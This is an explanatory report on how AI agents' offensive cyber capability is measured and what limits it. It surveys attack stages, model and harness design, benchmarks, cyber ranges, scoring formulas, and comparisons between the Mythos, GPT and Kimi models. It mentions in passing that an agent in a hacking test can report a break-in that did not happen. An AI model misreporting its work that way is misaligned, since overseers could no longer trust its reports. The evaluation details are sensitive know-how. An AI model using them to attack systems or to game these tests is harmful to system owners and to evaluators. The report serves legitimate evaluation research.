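# What determines the practical offensive cyber capability of AI systems

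## What does an AI system need to carry out a cyberattack?

Offensive cyber capability is the ability to get into computer systems without the owner's permission and steal from them, alter them or shut them down. For decades people did this work by hand or with specialised software. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, can now do much of it, because much of the work is reading code, typing commands and interpreting the output. Security firms use these models for penetration testing, in which they attack a client's systems with permission to find weak points before attackers do. Attackers use them too. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in real attacks, from more than 20 countries.

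How far an AI system gets in an attack depends on the model, the software that lets the model act, the instructions, and the money behind the attempt. Researchers and companies disagree about which of these limits current systems. If the limit is reasoning, the danger should rise mainly when a laboratory releases a smarter model. But if models struggle to act on what they have already worked out, better software around an existing model could raise the danger just as much, without the warning that a new release provides.

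### The stages of an attack

An attack on an organisation usually has five stages. During reconnaissance, the attacker collects information about the target, such as which machines face the internet and what software they run. The second stage is first access, when the attacker gets into one machine or account. This access usually comes with few permissions, so the attacker then tries to gain more privileges, ideally those of an administrator. The attacker uses these privileges to move from the first machine to others on the network that hold something of value. In the last stage, the attacker carries out the objective, which may be stealing data or disrupting the systems.

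Defenders divide attacks more finely. ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' behaviour maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, now lists 15 goals an attacker may pursue. Several of these goals, such as hiding, disabling the defenders' monitoring and keeping a foothold, run alongside the five stages.

Some stages are much harder than others. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind call a stage a bottleneck when it is especially hard for an attacker to get through. They measure how much time, labour and expertise it takes, and how hard it is to repeat against many targets. On this view, AI changes the threat most where it makes a bottleneck easier to get through. Faster reconnaissance does little for an attacker who always gets stuck at the next stage. They also complained that tests of AI concentrated on exploiting vulnerabilities and neglected the work of staying hidden and keeping access.

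### Finding a vulnerability, building an exploit, running an operation

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that could let someone do what they should not be able to do. An exploit is a working means of taking advantage of that flaw. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* compares finding a vulnerability to noticing a weakness in a padlock's design, and building an exploit to making the pick that opens the lock. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) makes the same distinction and warns against treating the two skills as one.

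A model can be good at finding vulnerabilities but poor at exploiting them. In early 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, judged its Opus 4.6 far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. That April it released its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a limited group of partners. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the new model was much stronger at exploits.

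A third activity is running an operation, which means taking an attack on a particular network from reconnaissance to its objective. An operation may need several exploits, or none, since a stolen password also lets an attacker in. The attacker must decide which machine to try next, when to abandon a route, and how much risk of detection to accept, none of which comes up when a researcher studies a single program. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview's skill at finding complex vulnerabilities worried them less than its ability to turn those vulnerabilities into building blocks for exploits and combine the blocks into complete attack chains.

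Much public argument about AI hacking comes from people having different activities in mind. Showing that a cheap model can recognise a flaw in a page of code provides real evidence about AI's ability to discover vulnerabilities, but very little about its ability to carry out an operation.

### Model, harness and agent

A model by itself only reads and produces text. It cannot run a program, open a web page or remember earlier sessions. The harness, sometimes called a scaffold, is the software that does these things for it. It passes the model's commands to the computer, returns the results, keeps notes and decides when to stop. Tools are the programs the harness lets the model use, such as a command line or a web browser. An agent is a model running in a harness and working through many steps towards a goal. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* gives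 the usual shorthand, "Agent = Model + Harness".

A harmless example shows how the loop works. Suppose a user tells an agent that a calendar program is printing the wrong weekday. The model writes a command to run the program's tests, and the harness runs it and returns the output, which shows that one test failed for a date in March of a leap year. The model infers that the program skips 29 February and writes a correction. The harness applies the change and runs the tests again. Now they all fail because the correction contains a typo. The model reads the error message and fixes the typo, and the tests pass on the next run.

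That small success took several abilities. Connecting a date in March with a missing leap day took reasoning, which means working out from the available information what is true and what would succeed. Noticing and fixing the typing error took execution, which means turning a correct plan into actions that work. The agent also needed intent understanding, which means inferring what the user wanted, because the user had reported a fault without asking for a repair. An attacking agent goes through the same loop, but without permission from the machine's owner.

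A test of an agent tests the model and the harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, so the score never reflects the model alone. An agent's account of its work can also differ from the result. In Anthropic's example, an agent reports that it has booked a flight, but the airline's database may not contain a reservation. Similarly, an agent in a hacking test can report a break-in that didn't happen.

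### What could hold an agent back

The simplest candidate is knowledge of software, published vulnerabilities and how security tools behave. Models learn much of this from public text, and researchers can also supply some of it. In *From Assistant to Agent*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) told each agent which published vulnerability its target contained. An agent that still fails with this information either lacks more detailed knowledge or has some other problem.

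An agent needs reasoning to draw conclusions from the facts available to it. It may have to see that two minor flaws add up to a serious one, or judge that a promising route leads nowhere. Intent understanding matters more as instructions get shorter. If an operator types only one sentence, the agent has to infer what counts as success, which systems are off limits and how much disruption is acceptable. A model can get this wrong by being too literal, a fault the security company XBOW noticed in Mythos Preview.

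Execution is difficult because commands time out, programs print misleading messages, and a single misplaced character can make a sound plan fail. When an attempt fails, the agent has to work out whether the idea was bad or just badly carried out, to decide whether to drop it or try again.

Budget differs from the other requirements because an operator can pay for more attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is $1-(1-p)^k$. An agent that succeeds 2% of the time therefore has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts. Carlini and colleagues used this approach to search for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A thousand runs cost under $20,000 in total. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which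 run that would be.

Repeating an attack helps most when success is easy to recognise and failure has no consequences. Both conditions hold when the attacker works on a private copy of a program. On a live network, a failed attempt can alert the defenders, so a formula that ignores this risk overstates the attacker's chance of success.

The effect of higher spending can also be mistaken for an improvement in a model's skill. Epoch AI found that the number of vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations rose sharply in the spring of 2026, just after Mythos Preview arrived, but could not say how much of the rise came from a better model and how much from the surge of money that Anthropic's partner programme brought.

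### Two hypotheses

Most positions in the debate rest on one of two claims. According to the reasoning hypothesis, practical capability depends mainly on how well the model can work out facts about the target and which attacks would succeed against it. According to the goal-and-action hypothesis, current models already reason well enough for many attacks, and practical capability depends instead on how well they understand what the operator wants and carry it out with tools that fail or give misleading results.

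Golden Gate Institute's *AI Capability Levels*, written in late 2024 and updated in May 2025, contains an early idea similar to the goal-and-action hypothesis. It describes an "agentic AI" that need not be much more intelligent or knowledgeable than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, but can carry out a long series of actions fairly reliably in a messy environment. The institute thought at the time that no such system existed at a level that would matter much for security, but such systems now exist.

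The hypotheses lead to different expectations:

| | Reasoning hypothesis | Goal-and-action hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger model in the same harness | Large gains, roughly in step with gains on reasoning tasks outside security | Gains mainly where the new model also follows through better |
| A better harness around the same model | Small gains, which shrink as models improve | Large gains, even for models that reason less well |
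| Vague instructions | Little loss, as long as the technical facts are within reach | A marked loss, with wide differences between models that reason equally well |
| Failed attempts | The agent missed the flaw, or its plan could not have worked | The right idea is in the record, but the agent dropped it, botched it or pursued the wrong goal |

The row on stronger models does the least to distinguish the hypotheses, because under either one a new model usually brings some gains. Evidence from harnesses, instructions and failed attempts is more useful for telling them apart. Neither hypothesis covers knowledge or budget in much depth, and either factor could explain a result that people credit to reasoning or execution.

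Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic lean towards the model as the more important factor. They write that nobody explicitly trained Mythos Preview for these skills, which followed from "general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". Autonomy, though, is closer to the goal-and-action hypothesis, so the sentence shows more clearly that the model matters than that reasoning does. AISLE, a company that finds and repairs vulnerabilities with AI, emphasises the surrounding system. Its *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (Fort) counts the model's intelligence as one input among several, alongside price, speed and the security expertise that people build into the harness. XBOW, which sells automated penetration tests, takes a similar view, and its *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) calls a model "a brain without a body". *Watching Agents Work* (Koyalwar), a study from the security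 company ProjectDiscovery, identifies the bottleneck as "getting from knowing to doing". The views of Anthropic, AISLE and XBOW suit their businesses, since Anthropic sells models, while AISLE and XBOW build systems that can run on models from several suppliers.

### Why the two are hard to separate

Training tends to improve a model's abilities together, which makes it hard to tell which of them makes a newer model better at attacks. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, observe that knowledge of the field, obedience to instructions and reliability with tools all rise as models get more capable. The internet company Cloudflare ran into this problem when it tested Mythos Preview and other leading models in the same harness. The other models found a fair number of the same flaws and described them thoughtfully, but only Mythos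 Preview went on to join them into a complete chain. A supporter of the reasoning hypothesis can argue that joining flaws together is the hard inference, while a supporter of the goal-and-action hypothesis can argue that the other models had found what they needed and failed to act on it.

Many comparisons also change more than the model. In *Big Enough to Break Out*, Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) compared an older system running Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, with a newer one running Claude Opus 4.8. (An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its parameters, so anyone can run or alter it.) The newer system broke into all three practice targets, while the older one broke into one. But the harness, memory design and degree of autonomy had changed as well as the model, and the researchers decline to say which of these changes made the difference.

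Failed attempts are also hard to sort by cause. Deng and colleagues read the records of 200 failed runs and attributed 42% to gaps in tools, syntax or knowledge. They attributed the other 58% to problems with planning and keeping track: agents forgot what they had found, committed too early to one route, or kept collecting information without using it. It is unclear whether the last of these is a failure of reasoning, so the split may not show that reasoning is the larger obstacle. Lovelace and colleagues saw something similar in the stalled runs of their older system, where the agent had evidence for a way forward but never turned it into a definite plan of attack. They call this a failure of planning and commitment. Koyalwar describes agents that named the right method and then did something else, and calls it a failure to act.

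Under the definitions above, an agent that never formed the plan failed at reasoning, and one that formed the plan but dropped it failed at execution. Telling the two apart requires a full record of the model's reasoning, but Koyalwar notes that the closed models he tested provide only a summary.

To separate the model's effect from those of the harness, budget and instructions, evaluators can swap the model while keeping the rest fixed, then keep the model fixed and change the others one at a time. But Hugging Face points out that developers often design a harness and a model together, so a harness that suits one model may hamper another. The results of a model swap then partly reflect how well each model fits the harness.

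## How is offensive cyber capability measured?

Swapping the model or the harness is informative only if the test can detect the difference. In every test of offensive skill, the agent carries out only part of an attack. Evaluators pick the target, often confirm that a flaw exists, and decide what counts as success. A high score is no evidence that the agent could do those parts itself, so it matters which kind of test a claim about AI hacking is based on.

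### Puzzles and single skills

The least realistic test is the capture-the-flag task, which comes from hacking competitions. The agent receives a small program or website with a deliberate flaw and must submit a hidden string, the flag, that it should be able to get only by exploiting that flaw. Cybench is a widely used public collection of these tasks. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, has its own suite of 95 tasks at four levels of difficulty. According to The Decoder, two security firms helped build the advanced tasks. One was Irregular, which tests AI models for dangerous skills.

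A program can check the answer to a capture-the-flag challenge, so scoring doesn't depend on human judgment. But the format also removes most of the uncertainty of a real attack. The agent knows that a flaw exists, that it lies somewhere in a small amount of material, and exactly what to retrieve. The challenges therefore test mostly knowledge and reasoning, along with enough execution to get the commands to work, and hardly test intent understanding.

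Isolated skill tests measure one ability at a time. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes a private set called Atomic Tasks, each built by experts around one basic skill, such as analysing an encryption scheme or dissecting a network protocol, though the hardest require the agent to combine several flaws. CyberGym, a public benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, draws on 1,507 known vulnerabilities in 188 open-source projects. The agent receives the source code and a short description of the flaw, and has to write an input that triggers it. Success usually means that the program crashes. The agent needs to understand a large body of code and keep trying inputs until one works, but it doesn't have to discover the flaw or use it in an attack.

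### Building an exploit from a known flaw

Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, object that a crash is only an early stage of an exploit, and their benchmark measures how far an agent gets after it. They use 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and several other browsers, and leave its normal defences on. For each flaw, the agent receives the source code, a short description, the patch that fixed the flaw, working copies of the program and the usual developers' tools, but no example that triggers the flaw. It has 300 turns, each consisting of one round of thinking and one action. Lee and Brumley limit turns because a limit on money or hours would penalise models whose suppliers are expensive or slow.

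The benchmark divides success into 16 flags on five levels. On the lowest level, the agent's input only has to reach the flawed code. The agent then has to trigger the flaw, gain some control over memory inside the engine's protective sandbox, extend that control beyond the sandbox, and finally run code of its choice. On the upper levels, the grading software sets a new random challenge on every run, so an agent can't earn credit by printing a remembered answer or claiming success.

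Which model ranks higher can depend on the level measured. In the May 2026 results, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 triggered 16 of the flaws and Z.ai's GLM 5.1 triggered 13. But GLM 5.1 gained control inside the sandbox on three flaws, while Kimi K2.6 did so on none.

ExploitBench also partly separates the model from the harness. Every model runs once in the same plain harness and once with added reminders, such as to submit what it has so far. Lee and Brumley also ran GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's harness for its own models. They exclude the runs with reminders from the main score because some models follow reminders and others don't, and following them is a different skill from building exploits. They attribute any difference between models in the plain harness to the models alone, although even a plain harness can suit some models better than others.

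Lee and Brumley supply the flaw and its patch, so the agent doesn't have to find a weakness or choose a target. It does have to reason about a very complicated program and then stay organized while carrying out the work over hundreds of turns. An agent that stalls halfway could lack either ability.

*ExploitGym* (2026), by Wang, Schiller and colleagues, starts the agent slightly further along. In each of its 898 cases from real software, the agent receives an input that already triggers the flaw and must turn it into a working exploit. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) covers the cores of the Linux and Windows operating systems. Its benchmark, KEX-bench, tests only for five intermediate capabilities, and the grading software confirms each one by inspecting the machine's state.

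### Real software with nothing planted

When a flaw is already public, the model may simply remember it. In Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, the agent faces a real phone, database, network service or piece of software, generally with its normal defences in place. Nobody has planted a flaw or told the agent where to look. Every model gets the same system, objective and starting position, including tools, information and budget. The objective might be to read a protected file or reach the contacts on a phone. Irregular hides a secret value that only a successful attacker could obtain, so it can verify success without knowing the route in advance.

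With this design, nobody knows how hard a challenge is. Irregular predicts difficulty from features such as the complexity of the code and how closely researchers have already examined it, sorts the challenges into four bands from Easy to Elite, and then checks the predictions against models' results. A single failure is hard to interpret because the challenge may be extremely difficult or have no solution, so Irregular judges a model on the whole set of challenges.

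On some phones, the evaluators also test for partial success by installing an app with a unique name that the browser has no legitimate way of learning. If that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past a barrier, even if it never reaches the objective.

Real software also changes, and a flaw that took original research to find in June may have a public write-up by September. Irregular records the exact versions and rules in dated snapshots, and warns against comparing runs from different months even on the same snapshot. Some challenges use old versions with known flaws, and Irregular marks these separately because they test the ability to build an exploit rather than to discover a flaw.

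FrontierCyber requires more reasoning about unfamiliar systems than ExploitBench does. Budget probably matters more, since an agent can search for a long time without knowing whether there is anything to find. The objective is still explicit, so the agent has little need to guess what the operator wants.

### Scenarios and whole networks

Scenario tests also require an agent to decide what to do after each action. Irregular bases *CyScenarioBench* on real incidents. It maps the attackers' choices as a tree of possible paths, then builds new simulated organisations in which an agent faces similar choices. The smallest tests cover a single action, larger ones follow one path through the tree, and the largest simulate a full campaign with several possible routes. Monitoring tools respond to the attacker, and some simulated employees are easier to fool than others. Irregular records whether the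 agent loses track of the situation, takes a wrong branch or fails to recover from its own mistakes.

Irregular's scenarios put much more weight on execution, and some on intent understanding, because the agent has to respect constraints while it pursues a broad goal. Irregular keeps the scenarios private. It published the design as a working draft that omits the number of scenarios and the rule for passing one, so outsiders will find it difficult to judge what a score means.

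Cyber ranges are simulated networks in which an agent can attempt a long attack that moves from machine to machine. The two ranges AISI used until spring 2026 start after the attacker has gained initial access. AISI records how many steps the agent completes and whether it reaches the end. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a newer range, Zero Energy, has no planted route. It therefore combines a simulated network with the open-ended search of FrontierCyber.

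### An open range in detail

*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) is a cyber range designed for other researchers to inspect and reuse. One part tests whether an agent can break into web applications, using 15 real applications with 110 vulnerabilities. Of these, 56 were public, 18 were previously undisclosed, and 36 are artificial ones that the researchers added. The other part tests what an agent can do inside a company's network, using eight simulated networks with 156 internal machines, of which 43 lie on an attack path and the rest are decoys. Some networks have antivirus software or a simulated defender that reacts to suspicious activity.

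The agent has 150 steps for a web application and 500 for a network, with a time limit of two hours. For a web flaw, the grading software checks that the attack had a real effect and struck the right part of the application. For a network, it checks markers on each machine that show how much control the agent has gained. Of the six systems that Liu and colleagues tested, GPT-5.5 running in Codex did best:

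| GPT-5.5 in Codex | Web applications | Internal networks |
|---|---|---|
| Average of three attempts, no hints | 16.1% | 31.7% |
| Solved in at least one of three attempts, no hints | 28.2% | 43.9% |
| Average of three attempts, with more concrete hints | 33.0% | 46.3% |

Claude Opus 4.7, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, averaged about 15% on both parts, which put it close to GPT-5.5 at breaking into web applications but far behind it inside the networks. These scores compare agents rather than models alone, since most models ran in their own supplier's harness.

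Without the range's hints, an agent attacking a web application receives only its address. The first level of hints identifies the pages that contain flaws, and the second adds the type of flaw on each page. Identifying the pages raised scores by as much as 22 percentage points, while adding the type helped less. Liu and colleagues conclude that finding the flawed page is a major bottleneck. GPT-5.5's results support this, since it found 35% of the flaws two interactions from the starting page but only 11% of those six away. Finding the page can't be the only difficulty, though, because about two-thirds of the web flaws remained unsolved even with hints.

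Inside the networks, a map helped several agents very little, while details of specific weaknesses helped more. The hints show where agents fail, but not which ability they lack. An agent might overlook a page because it failed to infer that the page existed or stopped looking too soon.

### What the scores mean

The solve rate is the share of attempts, or of tasks, that end in success. Evaluators often also report the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts, known as pass@$k$. If an agent makes $n$ attempts at a task and $c$ of them succeed, the usual estimate is

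$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts, drawn at random from the $n$, all failed. Labels vary, so it helps to check how a published number is defined. Liu and colleagues use "Pass@3 (Avg.)" for the average solve rate over three attempts and "Pass@3 (Max)" for success in at least one of the three.

GPT-5.5 solved an average of 16.1% of the 110 web flaws in one attempt and 28.2% in three. If it had the same 16.1% chance on every flaw, three independent attempts should solve about 41%. Some flaws must therefore be much easier for it than others, so repeated attempts help less than the average solve rate would suggest.

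Two models can have equal solve rates but quite different abilities. Suppose each attempts ten tasks four times. Model A solves the same five tasks on every attempt and never solves the other five, while Model B solves each of the ten tasks on two of its four attempts.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Solve rate | 50% | 50% |
| At least one success in two attempts | 50% | 83% |
| At least one success in four attempts | 50% | 100% |
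| Tasks solved on all four attempts | 50% | 0% |

Model B is more useful to an attacker who can make repeated attempts. Model A is more useful to one who can't, if it can handle the target. Their failures also suggest different causes. Model A lacks something that more attempts don't provide, which might be knowledge, an inference or a tool missing from its harness. Model B can evidently solve every task but does so unreliably, which makes poor execution a more likely explanation.

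Counting completed steps gives some credit for failed attempts. An agent that always stops at step 30 of 32 has a solve rate of zero, the same as one that never starts, but it is much closer to being dangerous. However, the steps are rarely equal in difficulty, so an agent that completes half of them may not be halfway to solving the task. For ExploitBench's main score, Lee and Brumley combine the flags from three runs, which shows the most a model can do but not how reliably it does it.

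### Time horizons

A time horizon puts tasks of different difficulty on a single scale: how long they take human experts. METR, a research non-profit, estimates such horizons for software engineering. Evaluators time experts on each task, or estimate the time, and then see which tasks the model can solve. A standard way to turn the results into a horizon is to fit a logistic curve:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

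Here $t$ is the time an expert needs, $h$ is the model's time horizon, and $\beta$ describes how steeply success falls each time the task length doubles. When $t=h$, the model succeeds half the time. With a horizon of four hours and $\beta=1$, it would succeed on 88% of one-hour tasks and 12% of sixteen-hour tasks. Evaluators who want a stricter standard can find the task length at which the same curve reaches 80%, about 92 minutes in this example. The horizon describes task difficulty in terms of expert time, and the model may finish the tasks much faster or slower than a person would.

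AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses the 80% standard and allows 2.5 million tokens per task. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the horizon of the leading models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or almost sixfold growth per year. In November 2025 it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then well above even the faster trend, and AISI couldn't tell whether they reflected a new trend or a one-off jump.

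Other estimates are similar. AISI calculates from METR's results that time horizons in software engineering have doubled about every 4.2 months over roughly the same period. Lyptus Research, which worked with ten security professionals, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. This agreement makes a doubling time of several months credible, though all three estimates are based on similar methods and many of the same models.

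AISI's estimate is weakest for the longest tasks. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert guesses for the others. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. The trend looks more reliable, since the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one of the earlier models is left out.

Horizons also depend on the token budget, as AISI points out in separate work on how much computing to allow in a test. Without the cap of 2.5 million tokens, the latest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. The 4.7-month figure therefore describes progress at a fixed and fairly small budget, and the horizons understate what the models can do with a larger one. The horizons don't favour either hypothesis, because longer tasks usually demand both more reasoning and more execution.

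### What distorts a score

Public tasks and their solutions get into training data, so a model may recall an answer while appearing to work it out. According to Irregular, some older Cybench results include downward corrections for this reason. Remembering a known flaw can still help a real attacker, but it is a poor guide to how the model would perform against an unfamiliar system. Private tests reduce this problem but are harder for outsiders to scrutinize. Liu and colleagues instead released AgentCyberRange in full, so future models may well train on it.

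Refusals lower a model's score if they are counted as failures. Claude Opus 4.7 declined to continue in 12 of its network runs, and Liu and colleagues left those runs out of its score. This is reasonable for measuring skill, because a refusal doesn't show that the model would have failed. But if the model refused more often on some networks than on others, the remaining runs aren't a fair sample. AISI tested models on Zero Energy with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results show what the models can do, which may be more than an ordinary customer could get from them.

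Tests without defenders make attacks look easier than they are. AISI describes the networks in its two earlier ranges as small and undefended, and says it is adding active defences. In AgentCyberRange, agents repeatedly set off decoy services meant to expose intruders, and triggered warnings in the logs. The score is based on how many machines an agent has taken over, so these alerts did not lower an agent's score unless a simulated defender responded. On a real network, they might have ended the attack.

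### Which tests still distinguish the best models?

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so highly that it can no longer tell them apart. Cybench was close to this point by November 2025, when the top score reached 82%, up from 10% in early 2024. Success on the hardest of Irregular's private tasks stayed near zero until mid-2025, then rose to roughly 60% by late autumn. In AISI's capture-the-flag suite, GPT-5.5 solved 99% of practitioner-level tasks and 71.4% of expert-level tasks.

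CyberGym remained difficult for only slightly longer. The best systems solved about 20% of its tasks when it appeared in 2025. By August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 84.5% and Claude Mythos 5 had reached 83.8%, according to TrendAI, a security vendor whose own system scored over 12 points higher. TrendAI attributes its lead to the software around the model, and says that about 30% of its solutions involved no call to a language model. Score differences at the top of this leaderboard may therefore reflect engineering more than the models themselves.

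Evaluators have responded by testing more of the attack. ExploitBench and ExploitGym start roughly where CyberGym ends. Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026) extended CyberGym into CyberGym-E2E, which runs from discovering a flaw to repairing it. FrontierCyber uses tasks with no known answer, and CyScenarioBench and the ranges also test the decisions that link one step to the next.

The new tests may soon become too easy, too. A later version of Mythos Preview completed both of AISI's earlier ranges. AISI then built Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model solved it in all 12 runs. The published scores for ExploitBench and AgentCyberRange date from May and June 2026 and don't include GPT-6.2 Astra, so they probably understate what the best agents can do now.

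## How much does a stronger model add when the setup stays the same?

To see what the model contributes, evaluators can swap it and keep the harness, tasks and limits the same. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, and Irregular later did it with two OpenAI models. The newer model did much better in both cases, but it is less clear which of its abilities made the difference.

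### Mythos Preview in an unchanged harness

Carlini and colleagues tested Mythos Preview in the same simple harness they had used to look for flaws with earlier Claude models. The harness isolates a program from the internet, gives the model a short request to find a vulnerability, and then lets it work on its own. In one test, the model had to turn flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits. In another, it made one attempt at each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs, and Anthropic graded the worst crash on five levels, from an ordinary crash to complete control of the program. Cheng and colleagues later ran Mythos Preview on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, the two benchmarks that start from a known flaw.

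| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for Firefox flaws | 2 | 181 |
| Complete control of an open-source program | 0 | 10 |
| ExploitBench: flaws taken as far as running the agent's own code, out of 41 | 0 | 21 |
| ExploitGym: cases solved through the intended flaw, out of 898 | 15 | 157 |

Opus 4.6's two Firefox exploits took several hundred attempts. The test left out the browser's sandbox, so these exploits alone would not have taken over an ordinary user's browser. On ExploitGym, both Claude models ran in Claude Code for up to two hours, with the targets' optional defences switched off. Anthropic ran its own models on both benchmarks, though ExploitBench's creators verified the results.

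The ratios may exaggerate the difference in skill. If an exploit takes ten steps and all of them have to work, a model that gets each step right 60% of the time finishes about 0.6% of its attempts, while a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes about 35%. A moderate improvement at every step therefore produces almost sixty times as many finished exploits. The crash test fits this pattern. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes on the two lowest levels, a little over twice as many as Opus 4.6, and the difference became much larger only at the top. Attackers need finished exploits, though, so a moderate gain in skill can still make a model much more dangerous.

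Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of them about building exploits, into a single index. On this index, the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave its partners in April was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had judged the two models roughly equal, partly because they had seen results from a weaker, earlier version of Mythos Preview, and partly because both models scored near the maximum on several of the benchmarks.

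The gain in finding vulnerabilities is less certain. Epoch AI knew of no public benchmark that could still distinguish the best models on this skill, and evidence from real projects is mixed. Mythos Preview accounted for 271 of the 423 security flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox in April 2026. In curl, a widely used program for transferring data, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it went deeper than earlier tools. But curl does far less than a browser, and other AI scanners had already checked its code, so there may have been little left to find.

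### Skills that nobody trained directly

Anthropic says it didn't explicitly train Mythos Preview for these skills. The model's *System Card* (2026) is consistent with that, since it describes a leap on many benchmarks, not only those about security. If this is right, a developer can unintentionally make a model much better at cyberattacks just by making it better at programming.

The statement is narrower than it may sound, because a model can learn a lot about security without training aimed at it. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview sometimes referred to published exploit walkthroughs when asked to attack known flaws in Linux. They therefore put more weight on previously unknown flaws, for which the model couldn't have remembered an answer. It may still have drawn on its knowledge of similar flaws.

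According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), another developer removed collections of exploits, malware source code and practical guidance on attacks from the training data for its Beam model. It also trained the model to refuse harmful cyber requests. Beam's offensive ability on capture-the-flag tasks was still "competent but clearly bounded", so some of the skill evidently survives this kind of filtering. The result doesn't show how much the filtering reduced this ability, because there was no unfiltered Beam to compare. The developer also expects a stronger harness to raise the scores.

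### From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship. Irregular did the work with OpenAI. On FrontierCyber, the set of real systems with no planted flaws, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

| Average success rate | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
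| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic tasks: attacking simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic tasks: researching and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic tasks: evading detection | 51% | 52% |

FrontierCyber's difficulty bands are predictions, and these results don't support them very well. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. The table is therefore better evidence of a large overall gain than of how difficult a challenge each model can solve.

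GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol were tested on the same snapshot of FrontierCyber. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges on an earlier snapshot, including 5% of the Hard ones. Comparing GPT-6 Astra's new score with that older one would have attributed too much of the difference to the model.

The earlier results also show that a new release doesn't always bring a large gain. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11% on Easy challenges, compared with 6% for GPT-5.5. It led by about three percentage points on CyScenarioBench, and the two models scored almost the same on the atomic tasks. Irregular judged the newer model equal to the older one or slightly stronger.

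GPT-6 Astra's gains were also uneven. It more than doubled the success rate on CyScenarioBench, which tests long operations, but was no better at evading detection. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that one general ability improves all the others. Irregular doesn't explain the difference, but an agent may find evasion difficult because it often gets no sign that a defender has noticed it, and better reasoning can't make up for that missing information.

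Testers have reported different results for GPT-6 Astra against well-defended systems. Irregular found that it could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. In one successful case, the model ran its own code inside a common browser, but with the browser's content sandbox disabled. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes expert-led assessments in which the model used previously unknown flaws to run code in hardened browsers. Different targets, larger budgets or expert guidance could explain the difference. A fixed setup allows a fair comparison between two models, but it doesn't show the most that either can do.

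The same turn limit can hold back one model more than another. OpenAI built a version of ExploitBench from flaws dating from June to August 2026, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 39% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol often hit the benchmark's 300-turn limit, and that it scored 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. Using that higher score reduces GPT-6 Astra's advantage from about seven times to a little over three times.

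### AISLE's small models

Fort, the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, disputed how much of Anthropic's April results required a model like Mythos Preview. He took code containing two of the flaws Anthropic had showcased and gave it to small or cheap models, most of them open-weight. For one flaw, in FreeBSD's file-sharing service, he gave eight models the flawed function, some context about where its input came from, and a request to look for vulnerabilities. Each model answered once, without tools. All eight found the flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens.

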